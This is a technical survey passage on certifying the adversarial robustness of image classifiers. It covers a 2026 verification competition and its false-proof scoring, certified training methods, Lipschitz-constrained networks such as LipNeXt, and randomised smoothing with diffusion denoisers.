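One benchmark is built from six image classifiers whose training was meant to make proofs easier. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out.

Even this 5% leaves basic comparisons unresolved. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 2/255, and one has wider layers than the other.

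| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The upper end of each range assumes that every image that timed out is robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust of the two. Kaulen argues that better training for certification is of limited use if the resulting guarantees take too long to prove.

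For the competition, he chose ten images per network: four that α,β-CROWN had settled within 100 seconds, three that took it longer, and three that had timed out. Time limits averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck 33, while no other tool settled more than 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as the two leaders, but no proofs.

### Incorrect answers and a vibe-coded verifier

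Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes false proofs and faulty or missing counterexamples. Users of a verifier can easily detect a faulty counterexample by running the network, but a false proof may go unnoticed. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 incorrect answers. Its developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

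The penalty can outweigh many correct answers. NeuralSAT settled 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier instances correctly, but 86 incorrect answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. A false proof therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench addresses this by including hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN gave its only incorrect answer there.

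Other benchmarks offer less protection against false proofs. ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 of the vision-transformer instances, and no tool refuted any of them. On CIFAR-100, ACT produced only 35 proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 127. ACT's method may suit transformers unusually well, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers had already removed every image on which PGD with 1,000 restarts succeeded, so any remaining counterexamples would be hard to find. These 200 claims account for most of the 56 points that separated α,β-CROWN from a perfect score.

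Vibecheck came second without a single incorrect answer. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software that a language model writes from a person's instructions. They built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, using mostly the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines known techniques, such as α-CROWN's adjustable slopes and the mixed-integer encoding, with a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. (Like several other entrants, Bak also co-wrote the competition report.)

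Verification probably suits this way of working, because public benchmarks and published methods let an agent test each change to the code. But a verifier is only as trustworthy as its code, and one with a clean record in the competition may still have produced false proofs that no other tool could refute.

Independent proof checking would reduce this dependence on the verifier's code. In the example, suppose a verifier reports that z cannot reach 2.5 while both ReLUs are on. In this case z = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1. Multiplying this inequality by 2 gives z ≤ 2, which contradicts z ≥ 2.5. The verifier can output the multipliers it used, and a much simpler program can check the arithmetic. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe an independent checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou.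 Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require such proofs, but call this a longer-term goal.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most proofs treat a network as a formula over real numbers, while a computer rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Suppose a program computes a margin as

(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 − 0.5

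for an input x between 1 and 2. Over the real numbers, the margin is always at least 0.5. But the program rounds the first sum back to 100 million, so it gets −0.5 every time. A proof that the margin stays positive would be true of the formula and false of the program.

Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so the errors are usually tiny and matter only if the worst margin is close to zero. The errors can differ between machines, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

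A verifier's calculations also have rounding errors. If the true worst margin is −0.0000001, a small error can make the computed lower bound positive and produce a false proof. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by no more than a small tolerance, which effectively enlarged S. For a pixel of 0.8 and a budget of 0.1, a verifier might correctly prove that no value up to 0.9 causes an error while another tool returned a counterexample at 0.90001, and both answers could count as correct.

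In 2026, a counterexample had to lie within S exactly. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and checked the output:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample earned full points, and any tool that had claimed a proof received a penalty.
- If the output violated the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earned full points, but tools that had claimed a proof kept theirs.

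Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points when the margin is almost exactly zero. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run itself rounds, so the status of such cases may depend on the software. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) instead aim their proofs at the program that runs the network, including its rounding.

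## Building networks that can be certified

A verifier can prove little about a network that wasn't trained to be verifiable. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The network kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, but a branch-and-bound verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

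Faster methods bound one layer at a time, and on ordinary networks their errors multiply. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can magnify a change by at most a factor of 2, so each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and multiplying the two gives a bound of 4. But the two layers together return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For ten such pairs the bound is 4¹⁰, and a certified radius based on it would be about a million times too small.

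Designers can make a network easier to certify by training it so that simple bounds become tight, which works best for ℓ∞ budgets. For ℓ2 budgets, they usually build the network from layers that cannot magnify a change in their input.

### Training on a bound instead of an attack

While adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, certified training minimises an upper bound. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), has four steps for each batch:

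1. Replace every input value with the range from ε below it to ε above it.
2. Carry the ranges through the network with interval arithmetic, which gives a lowest and a highest possible score for each class.
3. Compute the cross-entropy for the lowest score of the correct class and the highest scores of all the others.
4. Move the weights a small step against the gradient of this loss.

There may be no single input that produces that combination of scores, so the loss can be higher than the true worst case but never lower. The ranges also widen from layer to layer, and in an untrained network they would be far larger than the scores themselves. Training therefore starts with ε at zero and raises it gradually, for example over the first 20 of 70 passes through MNIST.

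IBP training changes the kind of function the network computes. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 4 for the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), although its maximum was 2. The output ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum, and interval arithmetic finds it exactly. If the loss depends on the interval upper bound, training pushes the network towards the second function, even though that function ignores whatever x₂ could have contributed.

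IBP training makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. The seven-layer network reaches 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 67.49% with IBP at 2/255. Only about 1% of the IBP-trained network's ReLUs can change sign within that budget, so a branch-and-bound verifier has very few to split.

### Why looser bounds often train better

Researchers have repeatedly found that training on a tighter bound often gives worse results, even though a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss that the defender wants to lower. For example, linear relaxations such as CROWN usually give tighter bounds than intervals on a trained network, but training on them often gives worse results than training on intervals.

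One explanation, which Mao and colleagues take from earlier work, is that tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly. Suppose a method bounds ReLU(a) from below by 0 if the range of a extends further below zero than above it, and by a itself otherwise. For a range from −1.01 to 1, the lower bound is 0. For a range from −1 to 1.01, it is −1. A tiny change in the weights has moved the bound by a whole unit, and the gradient gave no sign of it. Interval arithmetic gives 0 in both cases, and its bounds never jump. (Intervals happen to be tighter for this one unit, though usually not for a whole network.)

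Another explanation is that training adapts the network to the bound. Interval bounds are very loose on an ordinary network but nearly exact on one trained with IBP, so their initial looseness matters less than it seems.

One exception to the pattern is CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the final output. When Mao and colleagues tuned both methods on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP did better than IBP at 2/255 and worse at 8/255.

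### Losses that mix an attack with a bound

Training with IBP restricts a network more than necessary, especially at small perturbation budgets, while training with PGD restricts it too little for its robustness to be proved. The most successful recent methods combine the two.

SABR applies intervals to only a small part of the perturbation set. It runs PGD to find a damaging perturbation and then places a smaller box around it, still inside S. For example, with a budget of 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 can range from 0.40 to 0.60. If PGD pushes the pixel to 0.60 and the box is 0.4 times the usual size, SABR uses only the range from 0.52 to 0.60. This makes the ranges in later layers much narrower.

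MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of two losses:

(1 − τ) · PGD loss + τ · IBP loss

The best weight depends on the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues searched values of τ from 0.01 to 0.05 at a budget of 2/255, and from 0.4 to 0.6 at 8/255. At the smaller budget, lightly encouraging tight intervals is enough to make a network certifiable.

Neither loss is an upper bound any more, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid, because a verifier computes them after training without using the training loss.

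CTBench, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, compares these methods using the same architecture, verifier and tuning effort for each. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with all budgets measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
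| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.77 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

At 2/255, mixing improves both measures, with MTL-IBP about eight points above IBP in certified accuracy and eleven points above it in clean accuracy. At 8/255, the certified accuracies of IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are within 0.13 points of each other, and mixing mainly improves clean accuracy.

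The verifier is no longer the main limit on these networks' certified accuracy. At 8/255, it settles nearly every image on which the attack fails, so a perfect verifier would add less than one point. Certified accuracy is low because the networks are easy to fool. By comparison, the best adversarial training method in CTBench kept 42.48% accuracy under attack with the same architecture, and the leading network on RobustBench, which is far larger and was trained with synthetic data, keeps 73.71%.

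CTBench also shows how much earlier comparisons depended on tuning. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, the published certified accuracies were 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best later methods. With equal tuning and corrected code, IBP reached 93.80% and the best method 93.95%, reducing the lead from 0.52 percentage points to 0.15. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers had trained each network with three random seeds and reported only the best result.

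The methods also fail on the same inputs. Of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, 452 were not certified at 0.3 for any of six differently trained networks. If the failures had been independent, almost no digit would have failed on all six, so some digits are evidently hard to certify whatever the method.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, changed the attack half of the mixed loss. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network with adversarial training. A "student" with the same architecture then minimises

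(1 − α) · D(teacher on x, student on x + δ) + α · IBP loss

where PGD chooses δ to fool the student, and D compares class probabilities as in TRADES. The student has to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

Training on a teacher's outputs replaces a hard label with a softer target. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the student matches that ratio when its cat logit exceeds its dog logit by ln 8, or about 2.1. With the hard label "cat", a larger margin always lowers the cross-entropy loss, so there is no such stopping point. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

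At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the student reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy, while its teacher had 88.67% clean and almost no certified accuracy. At 8/255, the student reached 53.69% clean and 35.84% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues call these the best certified results for ReLU networks, but the student beat the best earlier method in their comparison by only 0.48 points at 2/255 and 0.32 points at 8/255. A second set of AD-CERT results in the paper, with the same settings, differs by 0.12 and 0.24 points. The standard-width network in the VNN-COMP benchmark described earlier has a higher certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255.

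The paper's largest claimed advantage also depends heavily on tuning. In a direct comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 5.40 points more than CC-DIST, an earlier method that also learns from a teacher. CC-DIST used AD-CERT's settings in that test and reached 59.80%, but its designer had reported 64.60%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap.

### How much depends on the random seed

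Such small differences would mean little if certified accuracy varied widely between training runs. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 digits per network, allowing up to five minutes per digit.

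At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, the networks had a mean certified accuracy of 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The standard deviation of their clean accuracy was 0.057 points. For networks detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the largest standard deviation in certified accuracy was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with the improvements that eleven papers on certified robustness claimed without confidence intervals. The largest of those improvements was 9.85 points.

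The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Le and Cao used ordinary cross-entropy training, which did nothing to make the networks provable. Their budget of 0.007 was also far below the 0.1 and 0.3 that are usual for certified training on MNIST. Mean certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference in the distance that each network tolerates produces a large difference in the share of digits certified. Results from certified training may vary much less between seeds. Still, the study shows that equal clean accuracy is almost no evidence of equal provability, and its advice to report several seeds is especially relevant when one method leads another by half a percentage point.

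SortNet, an older method, has a clear lead at 8/255. It certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images, four and a half points more than AD-CERT. It gets its certificates from an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### A certificate from the margin

Interval arithmetic suits ℓ∞ budgets because the perturbation set is a box. It is useless for most ℓ2 budgets. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1 can change any single pixel from black to white, so the smallest box that contains the perturbation set allows every possible image. For ℓ2 budgets, designers instead limit the Lipschitz constant L of the network's map from input to class scores.

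The certificate follows in a few steps. Let v be the change in the scores when the input changes by δ. By the definition of L, the length of v is at most L‖δ‖. The margin over another class changes by the change in the correct score minus the change in the other score. For a v of given length, the margin falls fastest when the correct score drops by ‖v‖/√2 and the other score rises by the same amount. The margin then falls by √2 · ‖v‖, which is at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. It therefore cannot reach zero within an ℓ2 distance of

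margin / (√2 · L)

The margin comes from running the network once, so the certificate costs no more than the prediction.

A large margin gives little robustness if it shrinks quickly as the input changes. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but the margin drops to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24, for which the formula requires a margin of only 0.34. The ResNet's margin falls by roughly 146 per unit of distance, while the other network's margin can never fall by more than √2 per unit.

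### Layers that cannot magnify a change

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. ReLUs meet this condition. A layer of weighted sums meets it if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector.

Dividing W by its largest magnification stops the layer from magnifying any change, but it can make the network nearly useless. A layer that magnifies one direction by 2 and another by 0.5 would then magnify them by 1 and 0.25. Five such layers would shrink the second direction by a factor of about 1,000, along with any margin that depends on it. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns a change of (0.1, 0) into (0.06, 0.08), which also has length 0.1.

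Brau and colleagues sort the many ways of obtaining such matrices by where the constraint acts:

- **In the loss.** A penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix, is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Training then draws the weights towards orthogonality but rarely gets all the way, so L is only close to 1.
- **In the layer.** Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into an orthogonal W. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number t, and the result is a rotation by the angle t. The constraint holds for every θ, but each training step has to compute the formula and differentiate through it.
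- **In the optimiser.** The weights start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by a small rotation instead of adding a correction. They stay orthogonal, apart from numerical error, without a penalty or a conversion formula. The method works for matrices but not directly for the filters of a convolutional network.

Averaging a classifier's answers over random noise in its input also limits how fast the averaged answer can change as the input changes, without constraining the weights. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so designs that constrain the weights do not extend directly to transformers.

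A network built from these layers can have L = 1 and still certify only radii of almost zero, if its margins are tiny. Training therefore has to aim for a large enough margin. To certify a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, the margin must exceed √2 × 0.14, or 0.20. One option is a hinge loss that penalises only margins below 0.20. A method called GloRo instead adds an extra class, "not certified", whose score is 0.20 above the runner-up's. An image is certified at this radius exactly when the top class still beats the extra one, so ordinary cross-entropy can train the network for accuracy and certification together.

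### LipNeXt and the effect of scale

Until recently, most networks of this kind were small, partly because keeping the matrices orthogonal took so much computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) put the constraint in the optimiser and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. Each update uses a matrix exponential, which the first few terms of a series approximate well when the update is small. The approximation errors accumulate, so after every pass through the data the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

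LipNeXt has no convolutions. It combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels (the separate grids of values within a layer) one position up, down, left or right. A shift only rearranges values, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, the only convolutions that preserve the length of every input are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

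The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results with synthetic training images and those of BRONet, the best earlier network. The radii are ℓ2 distances, so they are not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ budgets above. A radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step each.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
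|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Doubling the size of LipNeXt raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but certified accuracy at the largest radius by only 0.9 points, which suggests that scale helps less when the certified radius is larger.

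LipNeXt can be roughly compared with the ℓ∞ networks because an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.95/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255. The largest LipNeXt therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1.95/255, compared with AD-CERT's 65.08% at 2/255. LipNeXt has much higher clean accuracy, but it is a far larger network and was trained with synthetic data, so the comparison does not show which approach is better.

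On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for ℓ2 radii of 36/255 and 1. Even a perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a standard image, changes each value by only about two-thirds of a brightness step.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic data | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
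| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The eight-point gain at a radius of 1 was measured against a network about forty times smaller. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet without synthetic data, but only half a point ahead of BRONet with it. Going from one to two billion parameters raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy by 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 1.3 points at a radius of 1. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening the layers helped much more than adding layers. Quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth of a similar network raised it only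 from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### What a Lipschitz constraint rules out

Certified accuracy might be low because networks with L = 1 cannot represent the functions they need. The absolute value |x| is a simple test, since it never changes faster than its input. An ordinary network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is longer by a factor of √2, so keeping that layer at L = 1 means dividing by √2. Adding the two outputs requires a second division by √2. The network then computes |x|/2, which halves the margin.

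A sorting unit, which takes two values and outputs the larger one first, avoids the loss. It turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 then gives exactly |x|. Cem Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks of sorting units can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm to measure changes and does not automatically carry over to ℓ2.

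ReLUs can also suffice if the layers have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, as Davide Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 for functions with a single output. It is still unknown whether this holds for functions that output a list of class scores, so the architecture could still be one cause of low accuracy.

### The need for more data

The evidence for a shortage of data is more direct. When LipNeXt was trained on CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, enlarging it from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting. With synthetic images, a network with 256 million parameters reached a certified accuracy of 54.9%.

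In 2025, Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert measured how certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the size of the training set. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5%. If that means percentage points, a gain of 30 points would take six doublings, or 64 times as many images. The trend must flatten at some point, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and generated images may be less useful than new photographs. More data will probably keep helping, but each further gain of the same size will require many more images than the last.

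### When the certificate itself is wrong

Although a Lipschitz certificate takes little computation, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of GloRo while writing their own certifier and proving its code correct. In one demonstration, described by Brau and colleagues, the GloRo code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on more digits than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

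A common source of such errors is the power method, which many programs use to estimate how much a matrix can magnify a vector. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and measures the magnification. For a matrix that triples the first of two values and leaves the second alone, starting at (1, 1) gives 2.24 after one step and 2.86 after two, approaching the true answer of 3 from below. Because the certificate divides by L, stopping after one step would make the radius 34% too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the answer from above, so stopping early only makes the certificate smaller than necessary.

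Rounding poses a similar risk. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, and its matrices are orthogonal only up to numerical error. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant L is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, not just in the final certification step. A magnification of 1.001 in each of 32 layers would raise L by about 3%. A designer could correct for this increase, but only after measuring it with a method that never underestimates it.

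## Certifying by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one with an ℓ2 certificate, without restricting its architecture or weights. The new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, takes a vote. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier (the base model) on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If f is the base model, the smoothed classifier is

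g(x) = the class c with the largest probability that f(x + noise) = c

The method adds noise to each input value independently, drawing it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so each class's share of the vote changes only slightly, even if f's output changes sharply between nearby inputs.

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first used this idea for certificates, and Bai Li and colleagues improved their bound, but both bounds were smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify.

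### How far the vote can shift

Let p_A be the probability of the base model's most frequent answer under the noise, and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and sometimes smaller radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this is 0.64.

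For two classes, the proof looks for the worst base model that fits the known probability:

1. Suppose f answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies of x. An attacker adds δ, which centres the noise on x + δ. The proof needs the lowest possible share of "cat" there.
2. The worst f answers "cat" at points that are common around x but rare around x + δ. It therefore starts with the points where the second density is smallest relative to the first, and adds more until they make up 90% of the noise around x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, shows that no other choice is worse.
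3. For Gaussian noise, this ratio of densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a half-space: it answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and "dog" on the other. To capture 90% of the noise, the boundary has to be 1.28σ, or 0.64, from x.
4. Moving a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary lowers the share of "cat" to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ). After a move of 0.3 it is still 75%, and it reaches 50% at 0.64.

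The four-pixel classifier has a flat boundary too, so it is a worst case. At σ = 0.1, it classifies 82% of noisy copies as "cat", and 0.1 · Φ⁻¹(0.82) gives a radius of 0.091, which equals the smallest ℓ2 perturbation calculated earlier.

### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Choose σ, the same for every input, and train the base model on images with that much noise.
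2. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
3. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count, because the candidate won that vote partly by luck.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001.
5. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

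With σ = 0.5 and 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. The last step gives up some valid certificates. If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18, but the procedure abstains.

The certified radius is limited even when the vote is unanimous. If all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. At σ = 0.5, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9, even for a base model that gives every image the same answer. Using a million copies would raise this limit only to about 2.2. Certifying a larger radius usually requires a larger σ, which hides more of the image.

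### What smoothing achieved on ImageNet in 2019

Cohen and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and certified a sample of 500 ImageNet test images.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The original table gives σ = 0.5 for a radius of 2, but the largest radius that can be certified with that σ is 1.9. The row above uses the clean accuracy of 44% that *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists for this result. That accuracy matches the model with σ = 1.

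The 37% at a radius of 1 is well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt reached seven years later with a deterministic Lipschitz certificate. Smoothing allows the base model to be as expressive as any other network, but each certificate takes far more computation and holds only with high probability. Brau and colleagues consider both to be serious obstacles to using smoothing.

### Time, abstentions and false certificates

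On a graphics card of the time, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies, and with 100 of them it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet.

The classifier answers only if the leading class wins the vote by more than chance could plausibly explain, so it abstains more often when fewer noisy copies of the image are used. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

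An attacker can also cause abstentions without breaking the certificate, which covers only the result of an infinite vote. In the example with a radius of 0.64, a perturbation of length 0.6 can lower the share of "cat" to 53%. "Cat" would still win an infinite vote, but 100 copies are too few to establish a lead that small.

The error rate of 0.001 applies to each certificate, so certifying 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues found that lowering the error rate hardly changed certified accuracy.

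### Diffusion models as denoisers

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images because its training data contained none. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues placed a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier instead of training a special base model. The theorem makes no assumptions about f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier combined.

Carlini and colleagues used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model is trained on images of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α falls as the noise increases. Dividing by √α gives x plus noise with variance (1 − α)/α, so one only has to find the noise setting at which this variance equals σ². Diffusion models typically represent brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1 scale, so noise with σ = 0.5 becomes noise with σ = 1, and the matching α is 0.5.

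The diffusion model then predicts the clean image in a single step. This is much faster than the usual chain of small steps, and the classifier was also more accurate on the resulting images. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the chain adds new noise at each step and so destroys information about the original.

The purification defence DiffPure has the same components, but the evidence for its robustness came from attacks that turned out to be too weak. The certificate here does not depend on any attack. A poor denoiser makes the vote less decisive and the radius smaller, but the proof still holds.

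On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%. Carlini and colleagues claim to beat specially trained models up to a radius of 2, but in their own table they do so only up to 1. At a radius of 3, they certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

Sampling may explain part of this drop, because the experiments used only 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image. With σ = 1 and an error rate of 0.001, a certificate of radius 3 then requires that the classifier label at most three of those copies differently from the rest. The gain at small radii does not come from the denoiser alone. The diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, and they were trained on more data than the earlier models.

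Denoised images also differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the classifier raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this kind of mismatch. *DiffSmooth* (2023) instead adds a second, local round of smoothing after the denoiser and reports higher certified robustness than eight other methods.

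### HyCAS and its two certificates

Newer methods also put randomness inside the network. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, present HyCAS, which replaces each convolution with three parallel branches. The branches limit how much a change can grow, and they multiply their outputs by random factors between 1 and 2. HyCAS has two certificates, each for a different classifier:

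- The first is Cohen and colleagues' certificate for the majority vote, with noise in the input as well as inside the network. It holds with high probability.
- The second covers the class scores averaged over the internal noise only. If these scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, the answer cannot change within a quarter of the margin. Since the average comes from samples, this certificate is also only probable in practice.

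The published algorithm computes both certificates and returns the answer with the larger radius, but neither certificate covers this combined procedure. Suppose the vote gives "cat" with a radius of 0.3 and the averaged scores give "dog" with a radius of 0.2, so the algorithm returns "cat" with a radius of 0.3. After a perturbation of length 0.1, the radius for "cat" could fall to 0.2 and the radius for "dog" could rise to 0.27. Both certificates would still be correct, but the algorithm would now return "dog". The paper also describes reporting the two radii separately, which avoids the problem.

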